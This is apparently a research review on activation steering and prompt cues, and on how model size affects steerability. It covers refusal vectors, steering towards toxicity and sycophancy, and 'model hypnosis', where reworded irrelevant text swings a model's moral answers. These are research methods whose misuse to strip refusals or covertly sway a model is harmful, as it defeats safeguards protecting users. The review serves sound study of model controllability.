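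In this theory, a stronger association makes steering easier in the sense that a given m has a larger effect. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small m, the increase in its prediction error is half the variance of M, averaged over contexts, times m². If every M doubled, the same m would have twice the effect on the logits and increase the error by four times as much. Halving m would return both to their original values. A model whose associations were all stronger would therefore need a smaller m, but it wouldn't offer a better trade-off between steering and prediction error.

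The size of the advantage also depends on how researchers set the steering strength. In this model, a stronger association tends to produce a longer steering vector because the two average states are further apart. If researchers rescale every vector to the same length before adding it, some or all of the advantage could disappear.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predicted curves on eleven real models. As m grew, the share of responses that expressed the target concept mostly followed an S-curve, though some models began producing strings of punctuation. The words that dominated at very high strengths generally had extreme values of M only when M came from the final layer. This fits the view that a vector's effect on particular words depends on how the output layer processes it. The experiments broadly support the theory, but they don't compare strong and weak associations while holding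 everything else constant.

### Does a well-separated concept steer better?

If strong internal representations made steering easier, a concept should be easier to steer when its positive and negative examples lie far apart inside the model. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested this on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including double spacing, narcissism and imitating Marie Curie. They built each steering vector from five prompts that encouraged the behaviour and five that discouraged it, with 20 questions for each prompt. GPT-4.1 then scored how clearly the steered answers showed the behaviour.

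Separation did not predict success (its correlation with the score was −0.045, p = 0.756). However, the score measures how much of the behaviour appeared under steering, rather than how much steering added. An assistant that is already agreeable would get a high score for agreeableness even if the vector did nothing. The paper also defines separation inconsistently, in one place as a difference between internal states and in another as a difference in how strongly the example texts show the trait. These problems make the null result much less informative than the number of behaviours suggests.

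Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the opposite on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction, and when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. One of Braun's measures, the discriminability index, divides the distance between two groups by the spread within them. A raw distance can be large simply because the states vary a lot, so Braun's result is the more credible of the two.

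Even so, as with Xun's probes, clean separation doesn't guarantee an effect on the output. Billa trained an ordinary classifier on Gemma-2-2B's states that was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer. Steering at the classifier's most accurate layer raised the probability of the target in the sequence task by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The argument that a stronger association makes a model easier to steer is therefore strongest for directions that affect the output, and weak if the concept is merely detectable.

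Bas and Novak's results also suggest that steering vectors can't always draw on what a model knows. When prompted to play public figures, Llama scored 89.1 out of 100 on average, so it had the relevant associations. When steered with vectors for the same figures, it scored only 51.4. For personality traits, steering did slightly better than prompting, with 90.8 against 87.9. Bas and Novak conclude that steering vectors can amplify a general disposition but struggle to retrieve a body of facts. The low score for public figures could also mean that one vector at one layer is a poor tool for imitating a person.

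### A strong prior as a starting point

The main argument that a stronger association makes a model harder to steer is based on the model's prior, the probability it gives to an answer or a way of behaving without any evidence from the prompt. A stereotype that makes "Julia" very likely after "wedding" makes "Ben" correspondingly unlikely, so steering the model towards "Ben" means raising a lower initial probability.

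Bigelow and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. In log-odds, it is a simple sum:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before the evidence + weight of the evidence

They propose that worked examples in a prompt supply the evidence, while a steering vector changes the starting log-odds. This is the reasoning behind their formula, log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α). The starting point b is the prior, and the last term is the evidence. The exponent is less than one because each further example adds less than the one before. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the target behaviour becomes more likely than not:

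N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

An example with invented constants shows the effect of a prior. Two models both have a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, but one has a weak prior against the target behaviour (b = −2) and the other has a strong prior against it (b = −6).

| | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the behaviour with no push | 12% | 0.2% |
| Probability after steering with m = 1 | 50% | 1.8% |
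| Steering strength needed to reach 50% | 1 | 3 |
| Examples needed to reach 50%, without steering | 4 | 36 |
| Examples needed to reach 50%, with m = 1 | 0 | 16 |

The vector adds 2 to the log-odds in both columns, so by that measure the two models are equally steerable, and the strong prior only means that a larger total shift is needed. Measured by the number of examples it replaces, though, the vector has a larger effect against the strong prior, replacing 20 examples instead of 4, because later examples add so little to the log-odds.

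Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on five personas that models normally avoid, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They asked whether the model would say a given statement, after showing it up to 128 in-character answers. The formula's predictions of N* correlated with the observed values at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. These are strong results for moderate steering on choices between two answers. At very high steering strengths, the models' answers approached a 50/50 split, even after many examples.

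The formula doesn't determine whether concepts with strong priors also respond differently to steering. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a and b separately for each combination of model and persona, so a could rise, fall or stay the same as priors get stronger. Narcissism, for example, responded less than the other personas to weak steering and also needed more examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that both the vector and the examples carried a weaker signal for narcissism.

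The two arguments are therefore compatible. A direction to which the output layer responds strongly should increase *a*, so each unit of steering moves the log-odds further. A strong association with the opposite answer makes *b* more negative, so the log-odds must move further to reverse the answer. If both *a* and *b* grow in magnitude with model size, a larger model's answers could become easier or harder to reverse, depending on which grows faster.

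### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

Experiments on factual knowledge test more directly whether strong priors make a model harder to steer. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) tested six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They put a statement such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before a question about Slovenia's capital, and measured how much the statement changed the probabilities of the possible answers. They call the average change over 600 statements an entity's susceptibility. They compared 50 real entities with 50 invented ones on each of 122 topics.

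A model can have learned very little about an invented person or place, so it should be easier to sway about them than about real ones. Pythia-6.9B was significantly easier to sway about invented entities on 73 of 122 topics with open questions, and on 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size and was not significant in the smallest model. Du and colleagues take this to mean that larger models have stronger prior knowledge. But the result compares entities within the same model, so it doesn't show that larger models were harder to sway overall.

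Entities that appeared close to their answers more often in the training text tended to be less susceptible, but this relationship was weaker, with a correlation of only −0.23. Rare pairs ranged from very easy to very hard to sway, while common pairs were seldom very easy. Familiarity seems to limit how far a statement can move an answer, but it doesn't seem to determine how far the answer actually moves.

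Size had a less regular effect when Du and colleagues made the statements more assertive by adding words such as "definitely". On yes-or-no questions, the assertive wording worked best on the middle-sized models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They suggest that smaller models were worse at using the context and larger ones had stronger priors. If so, susceptibility could rise and then fall with size, even when the steering method stays the same.

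An earlier experiment appears to contradict the idea that stronger priors make larger models harder to steer. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 32 labelled examples with every label reversed, so that positive reviews, for example, were labelled "negative". They then scored the models' new answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the examples would keep its normal accuracy, and one that followed them perfectly would score close to zero.

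The reversal had little effect on small models' answers, but large models often gave the reversed answer. Accuracy fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent in OpenAI's text-davinci-002, and to as low as 31 per cent in Google's PaLM models. Wei and colleagues point out that larger models presumably have stronger priors to overcome, though they didn't measure the priors. In the Bayesian formula, a larger model may start further from the reversed answer but learn much more from each example, so its stronger prior wouldn't necessarily make it harder to steer than a smaller model.

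Later work has weakened the idea that this ability appears only above a certain size. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight reversed examples to eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and concluded that models of this size can't reverse their labels. On one set of film reviews, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell by only 5 to 10 points after one example, but after eight it had fallen from 90.4 to 47.4 per cent, which is about chance. The model may have been partway through a reversal, since the Bayesian formula predicts that accuracy will pass through 50 per cent as a model moves to the new rule. Eight examples are also far fewer than the 32 in the earlier experiment.

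*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters could learn reversed labels in tasks that depend on understanding the prompt. Neither model is an ordinary transformer like those in the other studies, so the result rules out a universal size threshold but doesn't show where a threshold for transformers might lie.

How far a prompt can override an association also depends partly on whether developers have trained the model to rely on the usual meanings of words. Wei and colleagues found that when the labels in a prompt were reversed, the base versions of PaLM could follow them and score below chance against the original labels, but the instruction-tuned versions couldn't. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning models on tasks whose labels were arbitrary symbols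 largely restored the ability to follow reversed labels at every size tested, even though the training included none.

More recent evidence also suggests that larger models rely less on at least one kind of prior once they have context. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measured how much the general frequency of words affected the predictions of Llama base models on 200 passages of ordinary text. The effect shrank over the course of each passage and generally levelled off lower in larger models. The paper suggests that larger models extract more information from the context. Word frequency is a much cruder prior than a stereotype, but the result is another reason not to assume that a model with more stored knowledge will always rely on it.

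### False statements and random words

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, compared the effects of text that conflicts with a model's knowledge and text that doesn't. They used seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Each prompt began with one of four kinds of text and ended with an incomplete fact, such as "The capital of Germany is". The researchers measured how much the opening text raised the logit of a wrong word that appeared in it.

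| Opening text | Example | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Falls from 9.69 to 2.30 |
| Related true statement | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Falls from 7.06 to 3.90 |
| Unrelated true statement | "The water is warm." | Rises slightly |
| Random word | "Calculator." | Rises from 0.82 to 1.97 |

The Pythia models showed the same pattern. Differences in the overall scale of the logits can't explain this pattern, because the effects moved in opposite directions in the same models. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying words from a prompt and at filtering out words that conflict with what they know. In their explanation, filtering outweighs copying when the text is about something relevant, and only copying operates when it isn't. They inferred both processes from the models' output and didn't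 look for them inside the models.

The result for false statements supports "harder". Without any opening text, the logit of the correct answer also rose with model size, so larger models started with stronger support for "Berlin", and the false statement increased their support for "Munich" less. Random words shifted larger models more, but this doesn't support the steering hypothesis. Nothing links "calculator" with the capital of Germany, so the effect can't have come from a stored association between them. Instead, larger models seem more likely to repeat a word they have recently seen.

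The results for related statements fit worst with the view that associations make larger models easier to steer. Mentioning the Eiffel Tower and Paris should make other capitals more likely answers, and "Paris" received a large boost at every size. But that boost shrank by nearly half from the smallest model to the largest, while the boost to the correct answer grew from 1.35 to 3.34. In the larger models, the text seems to have acted more as a general cue for capitals. A richer set of associations can help a model find the right answer as well as lead it to a wrong one.

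### Steering along an association and against it

A small formula shows why studies of the same association can reach opposite conclusions. Let L be the log-odds of "Julia" against "Ben", k the strength of the link between weddings and Julia, s the presence of a wedding cue (0 or 1), and u any push that doesn't depend on the link. Then

L = k·s + u

Adding a wedding cue steers the model *along* the association. The cue changes L by k, so a stronger link gives a larger effect. Trying to get "Ben" while the wedding cue is present steers the model *against* the association. The push has to exceed k to reverse the answer, so a stronger link makes this harder. The table compares a weak link and a strong one, again with invented numbers.

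| Probability of "Julia" | Weak link (k = 1) | Strong link (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No cue and no push | 50% | 50% |
| Wedding cue added | 73% | 95% |
| Wedding cue, with a push of −2 towards "Ben" | 27% | 73% |
| Wedding cue, with a push of +2 towards "Julia" | 95% | 99.3% |

The last row shows how a study could miss the effect of steering along an association. If the prompt already contains the cue, a strong association has already produced most of its effect, and steering further in the same direction adds only 4 points. A researcher who measured steering this way would conclude that the strong association made the model harder to steer in both directions. To avoid this, the study has to treat adding the cue as part of the intervention and measure the baseline without it.

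A strong association doesn't by itself protect a model from steering, because a strong enough push can overcome it. Billa added a vector for "Paris" on prompts whose answer was "London". At layer 13 of 16, this made the small model OLMo-2-1B-Instruct complete "The capital of England is" with "Paris" and place Big Ben in the city's 16th arrondissement. The same method had no effect at the middle layer, where the readout failed to recover the answer. The model evidently linked England with London, but the vector had its own readable direction and overcame that link.

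The steering hypothesis mainly concerns pushes along an association. An unrelated-looking cue works because the model already links it with the target, as with numbers and owls. If such links get stronger with model size, a fixed cue should change the log-odds more in a larger model. Pushes against the same links should need more strength to reverse an answer, and association strength should not affect pushes that involve no link. A study of scale can test these predictions only if it records the starting log-odds and states which kind of push it used. The larger models' resistance to "Munich" isn't evidence against the hypothesis, nor does their tendency to repeat "calculator" support it.

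## Are larger models easier to steer through their activations?

The evidence doesn't show that larger models are generally easier or harder to steer with an added vector. Three small comparisons found larger models harder to steer, one study reported that newer and larger models were easier, and the broadest comparison found no clear trend. The studies steered towards different things and set the vector's strength differently, and such choices can create or hide a trend with model size.

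### How researchers make and add a steering vector

The usual recipe is contrastive activation addition. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* used it to make models refuse more or fewer harmful requests. One of its questions was "Can you help me steal money?", with one answer that declined and another that offered tips. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied the same recipe to seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It has four steps:

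1. Researchers run the model on each question twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't. Each time, they record the internal state at the answer, at every layer.
2. At each layer, they subtract the second state from the first and average the differences over all the questions. Raj used between 204 and 900 questions per behaviour. Anything specific to one question, such as money or theft, tends to cancel out, which leaves what the refusing answers have in common.
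3. They try the vectors on a separate set of questions and keep the layer where steering has the largest effect.
4. While the model answers a new question, they add the vector d to its state, multiplied by a strength m that can be negative.

The best layer to steer differs between models. In Raj's experiments, it was 35 to 52 per cent of the way through two Llama models and a Mistral model, but 63 to 70 per cent of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. A study that steers every model at the same relative depth may therefore underestimate how steerable some of them are.

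### Scoring the effect, and its cost

When a question has two possible answers, steering can be scored by the average probability of the target answer or by the average difference between the two answers' logits. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used the logit difference in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They measured it at seven steering strengths m from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Their measure of steerability is the slope of that line, which is how much the logit difference rises when m rises by 1. Because a logit difference is a log-odds, this score depends less on the model's probabilities before steering than a change in probability does.

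For longer answers, researchers usually ask another model to grade the text. The two kinds of score can disagree. When Raj had a model grade open-ended answers from 0 to 4, the average sycophancy score rose as expected, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. The average score for hallucination (made-up information) was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

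Stronger steering usually produces more of the target behaviour until the text starts to become incoherent. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) combined scores for the target concept, fluency and following instructions, and found that the total peaked at moderate strengths in Qwen-2.5-7B. To manage this trade-off, Raj set a maximum drop, in percentage points, on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect within that limit, then checked the choice on new questions.

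With a budget of 1 point, not steering was the best choice in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 choices held up on the new questions. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 choices held up. Even then, the models lost an average of about 10 points on school mathematics problems, which were not among the three protected tests. This loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

A budget of this kind would be a good way to compare model sizes, because it would show how far each model can move for the same loss. Raj's four models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they don't allow that comparison.

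### Why a fixed vector length is not a fixed push

Internal states have different lengths in different models and layers. A vector of length 10 is 20 per cent as long as a state of length 50 in a small model, but only 5 per cent as long as a state of length 200 in a large one. If a researcher adds this vector to both states and only the small model's answer changes, the researcher may conclude that the large model is harder to steer, when the vector was just smaller relative to the large model's state.

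*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that one method needed steering strengths more than 20 times smaller in Llama-3.2-3B than in Qwen3-1.7B or Gemma-2-2B. Because of such differences, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length.

Using the length of the state as the unit can also make a steering vector too large. In the model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) studied, states at the steered layers had lengths of about 244 to 391, while the difference between states for frightening and neutral scenes had a length of only 33 to 59. A vector as long as the state would have been about seven times as long as that difference, enough to produce broken text, so the study used the difference as its unit instead.

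The choice of unit also matters for the steering hypothesis. Setting the steering strength in multiples of the natural contrast preserves the advantage that a stronger association has in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, but setting it as a fixed share of the state's length could remove that advantage.

### Llama 2, OLMo and Gemma 3

*Scaling laws for activation steering* compared the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers added the refusal vector at one layer at a time and recorded the largest effect. They summarised the results with the curve

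y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. Nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models, and the next fivefold increase in size makes almost no difference. The curve also has three adjustable constants and only three points to fit, so the fit tests nothing.

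The study measured the change in how often, or how probably, the model gave the refusing answer, and that change depends on where each model started. Chat models already refuse most harmful requests, so steering can't increase their refusals much. The study suggested this as the reason that steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it at every size. The decline with size could have the same cause if the larger models started closer to certainty. The paper also describes testing different layers but not different steering strengths, so stronger steering might have moved the larger models further.

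Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. To generate examples of bad behaviour for training safety classifiers, they steered the models towards toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and answers unfaithful to a source text. They tried four ways of making steering vectors and ten steering strengths, and scored the responses for success, coherence and variety. They measured utility as the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one of them is low.

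The larger model had lower utility in 14 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method. The smaller model was significantly better in 8 combinations and the larger one in 2. The smaller model also had a higher average score for success alone, so the result doesn't depend entirely on how Deshpande and colleagues combined the scores.

However, both models received the same ten strengths, and the comparison seems to include all ten rather than only each model's best. One of the methods rescales every vector to a length of 1, so the same strength could push the model with longer states much less. Deshpande and colleagues restrict their conclusion to these models, which is sensible because they tested only two sizes from one family.

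The third comparison comes from a forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, which reports a quick experiment, run using Claude, on Google's Gemma 3 models. The question was "What type of bird is a caracara?" (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the model's states at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. The experiment steered each model at a range of strengths and measured how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model still solved.

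The useful range of steering strengths runs from where the model starts to say "owl" to where its coding fails. This range shrank as the models grew, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The same pattern appeared in the three smaller models on two more questions, about Australia's capital and the planets.

This design avoids much of the problem with units because it compares two effects inside the same model. That matters for Gemma 3, whose states are so long that *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) had to use a separate range of relative strengths for it. The largest Gemma models became incoherent, so the steering was clearly strong enough. But three questions and five coding problems are very little evidence, and a coarse sweep could miss a narrow range of useful strengths. The experiment also steered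 models against facts they probably knew, and stronger prior knowledge should make that harder anyway. The author thinks false facts may be especially hard to induce, but still finds the difference between sizes worrying.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

A model may also start to follow a steering vector and then stop. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated concepts (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal states into thousands of features, and strengthened one feature throughout the answer.

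In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included an out-of-place reference to a law of optics.

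Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved 3.8 per cent of 4,877 steered answers. The rate was below 1 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. None of the models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering caused the restarts.

When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the start of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, so much of the ability to notice the problem seems to come from reading the preceding text. But when they gave the steered model an equally long on-topic opening, its answers improved only about half as much as they did after natural corrections. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced the share of answers with a restart by a quarter, from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent.

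The study gives limited evidence about size. McKenzie and colleagues set the strength for each feature so that first attempts would average 30 out of 100. This makes the comparison of recoveries fairer, but the experiment therefore can't show whether larger models are harder to steer off topic to begin with. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so a smaller model that returned to the subject without one would score zero. Only one of the five models was very large, and McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of its size from the effects of its architecture and training.

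The largest model's recovery rate of 3.8 per cent is also small. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate of successful restarts to 14.8 per cent. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but no more successfully. Tests that score a single word can't detect this behaviour, so a model could look easy to steer on multiple-choice questions and still recover in a long answer.

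### Results against a general decline

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They steered the models towards concepts such as Paris, using neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is", and measured how much the log-probability of words about Paris rose relative to that of words about Tokyo. A concept passed only if its own vector raised this difference, the vector for the other concept lowered it, and random vectors did neither.

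They first used the same layer and raw strength for every model, and scored only the first token of the target. The effect rose steadily with size across the Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the length of the vector relative to the state varied between 0.12 and 0.27 across models, with no clear relationship to size. When they fixed the relative strength but still chose one layer and strength by hand, the share of concepts that passed was 50, 88, 25, 50 and 25 per cent, from the smallest model to the largest, which looks more like a decline.

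They then used some of the 24 concepts to choose the layer and strength for each model, and tested those settings on the remaining concepts. The table shows the average effects.

| Family | Effect by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 9.4 (0.6B), 17.2 (1.7B), 6.9 (4B), 13.2 (8B), 13.1 (14B), 4.9 (32B) |
| Llama 3 | 11.0 (1B), 13.1 (3B), 11.0 (8B), 4.5 (70B) |
| Phi | 29.4 (3.8B), 17.8 (14B) |
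| Gemma 2 | 21.0 (9B), 22.9 (27B) |
| Mistral | 7.0 (8B), 5.5 (24B) |

For the five Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. This interval accounts for uncertainty about the choice of concepts but not for the scatter between models. A standard regression on the five averages gives an interval from about −3.7 to 4.3, so a substantial trend in either direction remains possible.

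All five models with 24 billion parameters or more had effects clearly above zero, including Qwen2.5-72B at 7.1, so steering with simple vectors still works at these sizes. The drops at 32 billion parameters in Qwen3 and 70 billion in Llama 3 could be early signs of a decline. However, Wu and colleagues tested fewer layers on the large models and left out the weakest and strongest steering strengths, so a model that responded best to either would look less steerable than it is. The four largest Llama, Qwen and Gemma models also come from three different training programmes, and Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model had one of the strongest effects in the study.

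According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), researchers who steered open models towards 512 concepts wrote in *Science* that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the work, describes how the method trains a nonlinear classifier to find the most relevant direction at each layer, then adds a vector at every layer. It also adjusts the steering strength for each concept and model, which is an advantage over using a fixed strength. But newer models also differ from older ones in their training, so the result doesn't show that size itself makes models easier to steer.

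Earlier results were also inconsistent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites one study in which steering effectiveness changed unevenly with model size and another which found that larger models were not necessarily easier to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested Pythia models and found that the average effect was about 3.4 times larger at 6.9 billion parameters than at 160 million, though the increase was uneven.

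### Differences between behaviours and prompts

Differences between behaviours can be larger than differences between models. Tan and colleagues measured steerability on 40 datasets of questions in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769. When the prompts differed from those used to make the vectors, the correlation was 0.586. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

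This shows that a comparison based on one behaviour, such as refusal, is weak evidence about steering in general. Size could still have an effect, because the correlation would be perfect even if every behaviour were exactly half as steerable in the larger model.

Steering that works on average can also fail on individual prompts. In several of Tan and colleagues' datasets, the vector shifted the model's output in the wrong direction on almost half of the prompts. Part of the variation depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the target answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they made the vectors.

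Models of similar size can also differ a lot in how easily they are steered. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, choosing the strongest effect that left the text coherent. Formal tone and bullet points worked well in both models, while rhymes and screenplay format worked badly in both. Emojis worked only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama. Some vectors also lost much of their effect when the task changed from answering short questions to writing summaries or emails. Differences like these could easily account for a gap between one small model and one large model.

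### Why might larger models seem harder to steer?

*Scaling laws for activation steering* suggests that the extra computation in a larger model may "drown out" the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give an equation that helps to assess this idea:

final state = h + m·d + R(m)

Here h is the state at the steered layer, m·d is the added vector and R(m) is the sum of everything the later layers add. The vector stays in the sum, but the later layers may counteract it or increase the state's length so much that the vector is only a small part of it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes this somewhat plausible. Researchers added a vector and then subtracted it at progressively later layers. They found no evidence that the model had quickly converted the vector into a lasting state of its own, so the effect may depend on the vector persisting through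 many layers.

But dilution alone doesn't explain the other two declines very well. Strengthening a diluted vector should make it work, but the largest Gemma 3 models became incoherent before that happened. Deshpande and colleagues added their vectors at every layer, which should have made up for any dilution in later layers, but the larger OLMo model still did worse.

The forum post on Gemma 3 suggests that larger models may recall facts through more powerful mechanisms spread over more layers, so if one is disrupted, others can still supply "falcon". This is a plausible explanation for the results on false facts, although the experiment didn't look for these mechanisms. It doesn't readily apply to refusal or toxicity, or to Wu and colleagues' neutral prompts, which had no correct answer for the model to recall.

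Another possibility is that the average difference between two sets of states is too crude for a large model. A commenter on the forum post suggests that larger models may arrange their states in more complicated shapes, so moving in a straight line soon takes a state outside the range the model can handle. Another commenter reports seeing no clear limit when testing a different method on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The result in *Science* also fits this explanation. But Deshpande and colleagues tested the *Science* team's method as one of four, and the larger OLMo model did worse in nearly every combination.

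Poor calibration is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement between studies. Using the same models, Wu and colleagues found that steerability rose steadily with model size under one recipe and showed something like a decline under another. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until the researchers changed which tokens and layers they used to make the vectors. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that a more extensive search for good settings on its larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, improved every method. Poor calibration could explain much of the decline in Llama 2 and OLMo. It is a less convincing explanation for Gemma 3, where the tests increased steering strength until the output became incoherent.

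### An experiment that would separate these explanations

A better comparison would use several sizes of one model family, all trained on the same text, and find the best layer and strength for each model before testing on new prompts. The result for each size would be the largest shift in log-odds that lowers scores on a broad set of capability tests by no more than, say, 3 points. This would apply Raj's budget across sizes and would not need a common unit of vector length. If larger models no longer looked harder to steer, poor calibration probably caused the earlier declines.

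If a decline remained, researchers could add more of the vector at each later layer to keep it the same fraction of the state's length. If dilution is the cause, this should restore the effect in the larger models. They could also match the starting log-odds, then steer towards false answers about real places and about invented ones described in the prompt. If redundant recall is the cause, the decline should appear for the real places and largely disappear for the invented ones. Repeating the test with trained vectors, or with several directions at once, would show whether better methods close the gap between sizes.

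The test would need to include long answers as well as single words, with a judge scoring each paragraph for relevance. Those scores would help detect silent recoveries as well as explicit restarts.

To test whether stronger associations make steering easier, the researchers would also have to measure how strongly each unsteered model links the concept with the target words. None of the comparisons between sizes did this. If the hypothesis is right, steering should shift the log-odds more in models with stronger associations, even among models of the same size.

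## Do irrelevant cues in a prompt move larger models more?

Irrelevant cues can strongly affect both small and large models, but the evidence doesn't show that they generally affect larger ones more. Of four studies that compared sizes, two found a larger effect in larger models, one found a smaller effect, and one found no consistent difference. The most striking results come from an experiment that combined many weak cues, but that experiment didn't establish how model size affects the results.

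### Adding up weak cues

In that experiment, Boix-Adsera and Tessler asked Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and put an unrelated six-sentence story about a walk before the question. The model answered "yes" with a probability of 6 per cent. Rewording each sentence of the story without changing its meaning raised this to 99.93 per cent, and a different rewording lowered it to 0.000024 per cent. In log-odds, these three probabilities are −2.8, 7.3 and −15.2.

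They call this effect model hypnosis, and they produce it in four steps:

1. They write a template with slots. One template is a list of ten animals, each chosen from 200. The others are a 20-sentence story with ten paraphrases of each sentence, the same story with six versions of the typing errors in each sentence, and a block of 12 technical settings with six possible values each. The template ends with the moral question, a choice between the numbers 5 and 7, or the question "Are you conscious?". This gives 12 combinations of cue and question.
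2. For each combination, they fill the slots at random 12,000 times and record the log-odds of the model's answer.
3. They estimate how much each cue contributes, assuming that the contributions simply add up:

   log-odds = β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L)

Here s₁ is the cue in the first slot, β₁(s₁) is its contribution, and L is the number of slots.
4. They use the estimates to find the prompts that should have the highest and lowest log-odds, test the top and bottom 100, and keep the most extreme prompt from each group.

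The sum predicts the models' actual answers well, typically explaining about 75 per cent of the variation in log-odds on prompts left out of the fit, across 16 models and all 12 combinations. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers ran all 1,024 lists that can be made by choosing one of two animals for each of ten slots. The animals' separate effects explained 87 per cent of the variation, and interactions between pairs explained most of the rest.

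Cues that each have a small effect can have a large effect together. Suppose each of ten slots in a prompt can hold a cue that favours "no" or one that favours "yes", and swapping a "no" cue for a "yes" cue adds 0.6 to the log-odds of "yes". If the effects add, swapping all ten cues raises the log-odds by 6.

| "Yes" cues | Log-odds | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 5% |
| 1 | −2.4 | 8% |
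| 3 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 95% |

The first swap adds only 3 percentage points, which a researcher could easily dismiss. Random prompts also make the danger hard to see, because their cues mostly cancel out. About two thirds of them would have four to six "yes" cues, for a probability between 35 and 65 per cent, and only one in 1,024 would have all ten.

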